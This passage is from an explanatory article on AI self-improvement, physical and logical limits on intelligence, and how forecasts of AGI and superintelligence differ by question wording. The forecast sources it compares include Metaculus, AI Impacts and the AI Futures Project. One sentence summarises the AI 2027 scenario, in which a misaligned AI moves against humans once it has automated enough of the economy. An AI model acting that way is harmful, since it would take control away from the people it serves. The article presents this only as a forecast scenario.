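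Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain is about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI's benefit to programmers was not clearly above zero. Anthropic's staff later said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A twofold gain, the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, would give about 4% per point.

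This suggests that AI progress was not yet self-sustaining, but the conclusion depends heavily on r. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, the highest estimate above, r is about 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7%, below the estimated gain of 9%. That estimate is also an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues believe the gain per point is rising.

The speed of AI progress may not be enough to tell whether it will stop before superintelligence. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a reproduction number for AI research, similar to that of an epidemic, which is above 1 when improvements compound from one development cycle to the next. Compounding can begin before any acceleration is visible. Progress can also be fast for other reasons, such as higher spending, while the number is below 1.

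Tests of complete research projects show more directly what people still contribute. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions. The papers' original authors graded the agents' results and rejected both.

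Two papers are a very small sample, and companies have released stronger models since. Chan and colleagues also mention an automated system that came up with an idea, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop, where standards can be lower than at the main conference. Still, Kirgis and colleagues' result fits the pattern in mathematics, where AI has been better at proving statements than at choosing which ones are worth proving.

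AI might become superhuman at improving algorithms without improving much at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues consider this narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. It could produce rapid advances in software and mathematics, where results are easy to check, while progress on messier work remained slow. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* also predicts gradual change, in which AI becomes reliable at many things it can now do only 1–5% of the time but not intelligent enough to transform whole fields.

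Faster progress in a narrow set of domains wouldn't produce a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense unless the gains spread to other domains. They might spread if AI discovered a way to learn new skills from very little data, since that would help in almost every domain, including robotics.

### Limits on any intelligence

Even if AI overcame all these obstacles, physics and mathematics would still limit it. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. At that minimum, one watt could erase over 10^20 bits a second at room temperature, far more than today's chips can. Other physical laws limit how fast matter can compute and how much information can fit into a given space.

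For some problems, the obvious exact method takes twice as long each time the problem grows by one item. Multiplying effective compute by ten billion would let that method handle only about 33 more items. Perfect chess is similarly out of reach because there are too many possible games for even a very advanced computer to search.

Logic limits what any computer can do, including a superintelligent one, no matter how much computing power it has. Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable.

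In practice, a machine can often do very well without an exact answer. Chess programs use good shortcuts to beat every human without playing perfectly. Genewein and colleagues warn that for many problems, the only way to learn how good a shortcut can be may be to find it and run it.

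## When do forecasters expect it, and do their questions include physical work?

Published forecasts of very advanced AI range from 2027 to almost 2100. Much of that spread comes from forecasters answering different questions. Most surveys ask about AGI or the automation of human work instead of ASI, and some leave out physical work.

### Two questions on Metaculus

Metaculus is a website that combines volunteers' probabilities for future events into one forecast. In July 2026, its median dates for two forms of AGI were August 2028 ("weakly general AI") and October 2032 (the "first general AI system").

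To count as weakly general under Metaculus' question *When will the first artificial general intelligence system be devised*, a single system must complete four tasks, none of which needs a body. It must pass a Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. It must also work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, do well on a school-level mathematics exam and learn an old video game.

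The later date is for a harder set of tests, which Manifold's prediction market *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies. The tests include a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to identify the machine and both sides can send images and audio. The system must also answer expert questions in many subjects, solve programming problems and, given a suitable robot, assemble a complicated model car from instructions.

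The general system's other tests also differ, so its date might be later even without the model car, and the four-year gap between the two dates can't be read simply as the time robots need to catch up. Isolating the effect of the robot task would require asking the same forecasters the same question with and without it. Assembling a model car is also a limited test of physical skill, since a robot could do it on a clean bench and still be unable to fix a leaking pipe.

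Manifold has shown an expected date of about mid-2036 for the same criteria. This may not reflect a disagreement with Metaculus, because Manifold's figure is a mean and Metaculus's is a median, and a small chance of a very late date can put the mean several years after the median. For example, if 2029, 2032 and 2059 were equally likely, the median would be 2032 and the mean 2040.

The median forecast for weakly general AI has moved later even as AI has improved. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) gave October 2027 in February 2025, April 2027 in August 2025, and August 2028 in July 2026. Part of the later shift came from early dates passing without such a system appearing. In August 2025, forecasters gave a 25% chance that it would appear by 9 January 2026, and it didn't. Removing the dates that had passed by July 2026 from the August 2025 forecast,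 and drawing straight lines between its quartiles, gives a median of roughly mid-2029. The actual July 2026 forecast was almost a year earlier, so forecasters had probably become more optimistic.

Between February 2025 and March 2026, the forecast date for the first general AI system moved only two months, from July 2032 to September 2032, though Metaculus showed June 2033 in October 2025.

### What the 2050 forecast leaves out

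The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Its AGI question does not require physical work. A commercial system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system may cost up to five times as much as a person.

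The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median date of 2050 from the experts and 2047 from the superforecasters. These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Without that assumption, the experts' answers imply a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%) and a 60% chance by 2065, their upper quartile (three quarters of 80%). An even chance therefore falls around 2057. This conversion is rough because the median answers may come from different experts.

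The question also depends on opinion, because AGI "exists" when more than half of the panel agrees that it does, and they could agree years after AGI is built. The institute has had trouble with a similar format before. Its *Introducing LEAP* reports that the institute revised its first report after readers pointed out a confusion between predictions about AI and predictions about what the panel would say. Someone who expects 25% of panelists to describe progress as rapid isn't necessarily giving rapid progress a 25% chance, since she may be certain that a minority will describe it that way.

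### Tasks in 2042, occupations in 2098

AI Impacts, a research group, has asked published AI researchers two questions about human-level AI. The first is when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The second is when people could build machines to do the work of any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions include physical work such as plumbing. A machine only slightly better than human workers would qualify, so neither question is quite about ASI.

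Researchers in the latest survey gave an even chance that machines could do every task by 2042 and every occupation by 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). If an occupation is a bundle of tasks, machines that could do every task could also do every occupation, so the second date should be no later than the first. The survey's authors don't know why there is a 56-year gap, though they think differences in definition and wording contributed.

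Physical work can't directly explain the gap, since both questions include it. Researchers may picture short, self-contained exercises when they read "task", and a nurse's or plumber's whole working day when they read "occupation". If so, the later date reflects physical work and responsibility that they overlooked when estimating the earlier one. The gap was even wider in the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), where the dates were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations.

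AI Impacts also asks its question in two forms. Some participants name the year by which a milestone has a given probability of being reached, while others give the probability that it will be reached by a fixed year. Both forms should produce the same forecast, but someone who names 2045 as the year with an even chance might say only 35% if asked about 2045 directly.

The 2042 forecast is based on answers researchers gave in December 2024, although the results appeared in September 2026. Only about 10% of those invited replied, leaving 1,580 people in the analysis. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because their employers publish less than they used to. These staff see new models first, but they also have a financial interest in believing that the models will succeed, so including more of them wouldn't necessarily make the forecast more accurate.

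### From an automated coder to ASI

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, does try to date superintelligence. Its path has four milestones:

1. **Automated Coder:** an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
2. **Superhuman AI Researcher:** the company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI.
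3. **Top-Expert-Dominating AI:** the system is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
4. **ASI:** the system is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, as the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines it.

All four milestones are cognitive. The boundary isn't perfectly clear, and a reader of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) asked whether the third milestone includes visual-spatial tasks. But the group usually describes that milestone as the automation of all white-collar work, which excludes manual trades such as plumbing.

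In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder was mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's was mid-2030. According to the AI Futures Project, getting from the Automated Coder to ASI would take about a year with Kokotajlo's settings, which puts his ASI forecast at around mid-2029. Using Lifland's setting for how quickly AI improves at "research taste" (the ability to choose promising experiments), while keeping the rest of Kokotajlo's, lengthens that year to 1.75 years.

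The group moved its dates sharply in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and put the chance of reaching the third milestone before 2028 at 35–65%. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by a substantial amount. Other experts have also revised their views. Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that some think superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as 2027.

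| Forecast | What the AI must be able to do | Does it include physical work? | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | Pass four tests on a computer | No | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, first general AI system | Pass harder tests and assemble a model car | Yes, one task | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Outperform most professionals in non-physical occupations | No | 2050, if before 2100 |
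| AI Impacts, tasks | Do every task better and more cheaply than workers | Yes | 2042 |
| AI Impacts, occupations | Do every occupation better and more cheaply | Yes | 2098 |
| Lifland and colleagues, third milestone | Match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | No | 35–65% chance before 2028, without a slowdown |

AI Impacts' date for every task, including physical work, is eight years earlier than the Forecasting Research Institute's date for non-physical work alone. Including physical work should make the date later, so who answers and how the question is worded seem to affect the forecasts at least as much.

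### Forecasts of superintelligence itself

Few surveys ask about ASI. In October 2026, Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers when they expect it, defining ASI as a system that considerably surpasses the best human experts in a wide range of intellectual fields. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 5.9% (about six people) think it already exists, 20.6% expect it in six to ten years and 12.7% think it could take more than 25. In the same survey, 22.3% said AGI already exists, so part of the disagreement over dates is about how to classify today's systems.

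Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, told an Indian audience in October that superintelligence could be a year to 18 months away. NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away* also reports his view that AI is already superintelligent "in many ways" at mathematics but still weak in some areas of common sense. He is most worried about persuasion, strategic thinking and computer security, none of which requires a body.

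An older set of Metaculus forecasts comes closer to separating thinking from acting. In February 2025, Metaculus forecasters expected a superintelligent oracle, a system that only answers questions, about 20 months after weakly general AI. They expected the first superintelligent AI about 42 months after weakly general AI. The 22-month difference may partly reflect the difficulty of acting in the world, though acting on a computer is also harder than answering questions.

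Adding 42 months to the October 2027 date for weakly general AI gives April 2031 for superintelligence, over a year before the same site's July 2032 forecast for the first "general AI system". Medians can't strictly be added, and different people may have answered each question. But the order is possible if forecasters imagined a superintelligence that still couldn't build a model car, which the "general AI" question requires.

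### Forecasts of physical ability

None of these surveys asks when machines will be far better than people at physical work in general. The scenario *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in 2025, does give separate dates for cognitive and physical progress. The intelligence explosion happens in 2027. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a misaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with ours) could move against humans as early as 2030, once it had automated enough of the economy to survive without them. The scenario therefore allows about three years for physical production to catch up, with a superintelligence directing the work.

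Metaculus' *What will the percent change in people employed as laborers and movers* covers US employment in 2030 and 2035. It had only 35 forecasters, compared with about 1,900 for the question about the first general AI system. Employment in these jobs depends on how good robots become, but it is an indirect measure of that. The number of movers could fall in a recession, or rise if cheap robots led more people to hire moving companies.

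Even if forecasters knew when capable robots would arrive, they would not know when those robots would become common. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) consider a scenario in which robots suddenly become able to do most manual tasks. Manufacturers would still have to build them, which would limit how fast they spread. Brooks similarly argues that getting a technology to work at scale is orders of magnitude harder than satisfying the first few dozen customers. His example is a driverless taxi that left him somewhere other than his house after 20 minutes with customer support. These are good reasons to expect widespread physical automation much later than the first successful robot, but they have little bearing on when a purely cognitive superintelligence might appear in a data centre.

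### What extrapolation assumes

The early dates mostly come from extending trends. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project described a simple extrapolation with three inputs. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers at the leading companies twice as fast. He thought the gain (the speed-up minus one) was doubling every five months. An Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up.

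The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. If the true speed-up in August was only 1.04, which Kokotajlo treated as roughly the lowest plausible value, the gain has to grow from 0.04 to 19. That takes almost nine doublings and moves the date to spring 2030. If the speed-up was twofold, as originally assumed, but the doubling time is three and a half months instead of five, the date is November 2027.

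The method assumes that the trend will continue, that forecasters know which speed-up corresponds to full automation, and that the starting figure is accurate. The last assumption is doubtful because much of the data comes from Anthropic's surveys of its own staff. Typical estimates of the speed-up in those surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, but the first figure is a median among heavy users of Claude and the second is a geometric mean from a different survey.

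Kokotajlo was somewhat reassured that two other methods, based on company revenue and METR's time horizons, gave similar dates. But the agreement is weaker evidence because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods, and the group acknowledged that it might have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed its existing views.

The November revision relied most heavily on a report in which METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as it had historically. METR said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would be unsurprising, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up caused by AI. They then estimate when the Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive in several ways, which give medians from February 2027 to mid-2028. The earliest comes from their full model, restricted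 to simulations that match the 1.7-fold figure, and the latest from extending the trend in staff surveys.

Outsiders can't check much of this evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, and that much of this material had several plausible interpretations. The report is still better evidence than a company's own announcement, because METR saw the material and could disclose that Anthropic had removed it. But it covers one company over a short period, and Lifland moved his median for the Superhuman AI Researcher from about 2030 to 2027 largely because of it, so another report could move his forecast back.

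### What might intervene

Forecasters who expect slower progress think something will interrupt these trends. In the Cybernews survey, 52.4% of researchers said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, and only 19.4% were confident that current methods are enough. We can't determine whether AI needs a breakthrough, or when one will happen, by extending a trend in coding speed.

Members of the AI Futures Project have raised narrower doubts about their own model. In August, Lifland thought it neglected possible shortages of training data. Brendan Halstead worried that AI's judgement and reliability might improve more slowly than its technical skill, and that real research has more steps that must happen in sequence than a mathematical model allows. He lowered the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%.

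The writer Zvi Mowshowitz accepts most of the evidence for rapid progress but does not go as far as the AI Futures Project's forecast. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He notes that small changes in an exponential trend can shift the date a lot, and that companies or governments might decide to slow down. The AI Futures Project deliberately leaves out the possibility of such a decision, so its dates are best read as estimates of what is technically feasible.

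### How earlier forecasts turned out

Expert panels have often underestimated how soon AI would reach a given level on tests. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025). AI systems reached it in July 2025. One surprise doesn't prove that a forecaster is badly calibrated, since events with a 2.3% chance should happen about one time in 43.

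In spring 2026, the institute's panel forecast the longest software task that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The experts' median was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. The institute says in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that recent results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

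Another forecast may fail soon. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that the median expert gave a 60% chance of AI solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These famous mathematical problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, carry million-dollar prizes. If the claimed proof made with Claude holds up, AI will have done this within about a year of the forecast.

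Forecasts in AI Impacts' surveys have also moved earlier. The date for machines doing every task was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024, a shift of 19 years in eight years. That suggests the earlier forecasts were too late, but it can't confirm that the newer ones are right.

Even specialists who follow AI research closely underestimated the recent acceleration. A model by Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of his group, gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration either, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3-fold. Mowshowitz thinks they should have paid more attention to what the companies were already saying.

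Company leaders and other prominent optimists have also been wrong. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions by September, and only the one about the Mathematical Olympiad came true. Geoffrey Hinton wrongly predicted that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021, and Elon Musk wrongly predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 also failed, though his company came close to that share in 2026. The site chooses the "loudest" predictions, which are probably less reliable than average, so one in five isn't a fair estimate of how often optimists are right.

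*AI 2027* has a mixed record. In August 2026, its creators judged that events were moving at about 70–90% of the scenario's pace. They had been right about the automation of coding but wrong that China would merge its AI projects by mid-2026. By November, they thought the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. The two assessments measure different things, because the August one combines many indicators and the November one uses only the speed-up.

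News reports have sometimes exaggerated how much the group's forecasts have changed. The scenario was set in 2027 because Kokotajlo considered that the single most likely year, although his median was already 2028 when it was published. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) responds to articles that misunderstood the later revisions. Still, some of the changes were large. In December 2025, a new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one had, and within a year the group's forecasts had moved back towards 2027.

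In these examples, forecasters usually expected AI to pass tests with clear answers later than it did, and they expected it to take over whole jobs too soon. Radiologists outlasted the prediction that AI would replace them, even though reading scans is mostly cognitive work. A forecast that puts a cognitive milestone at an early date could therefore be right about what a system can do in a test but wrong about how soon it can replace the people who do the work.
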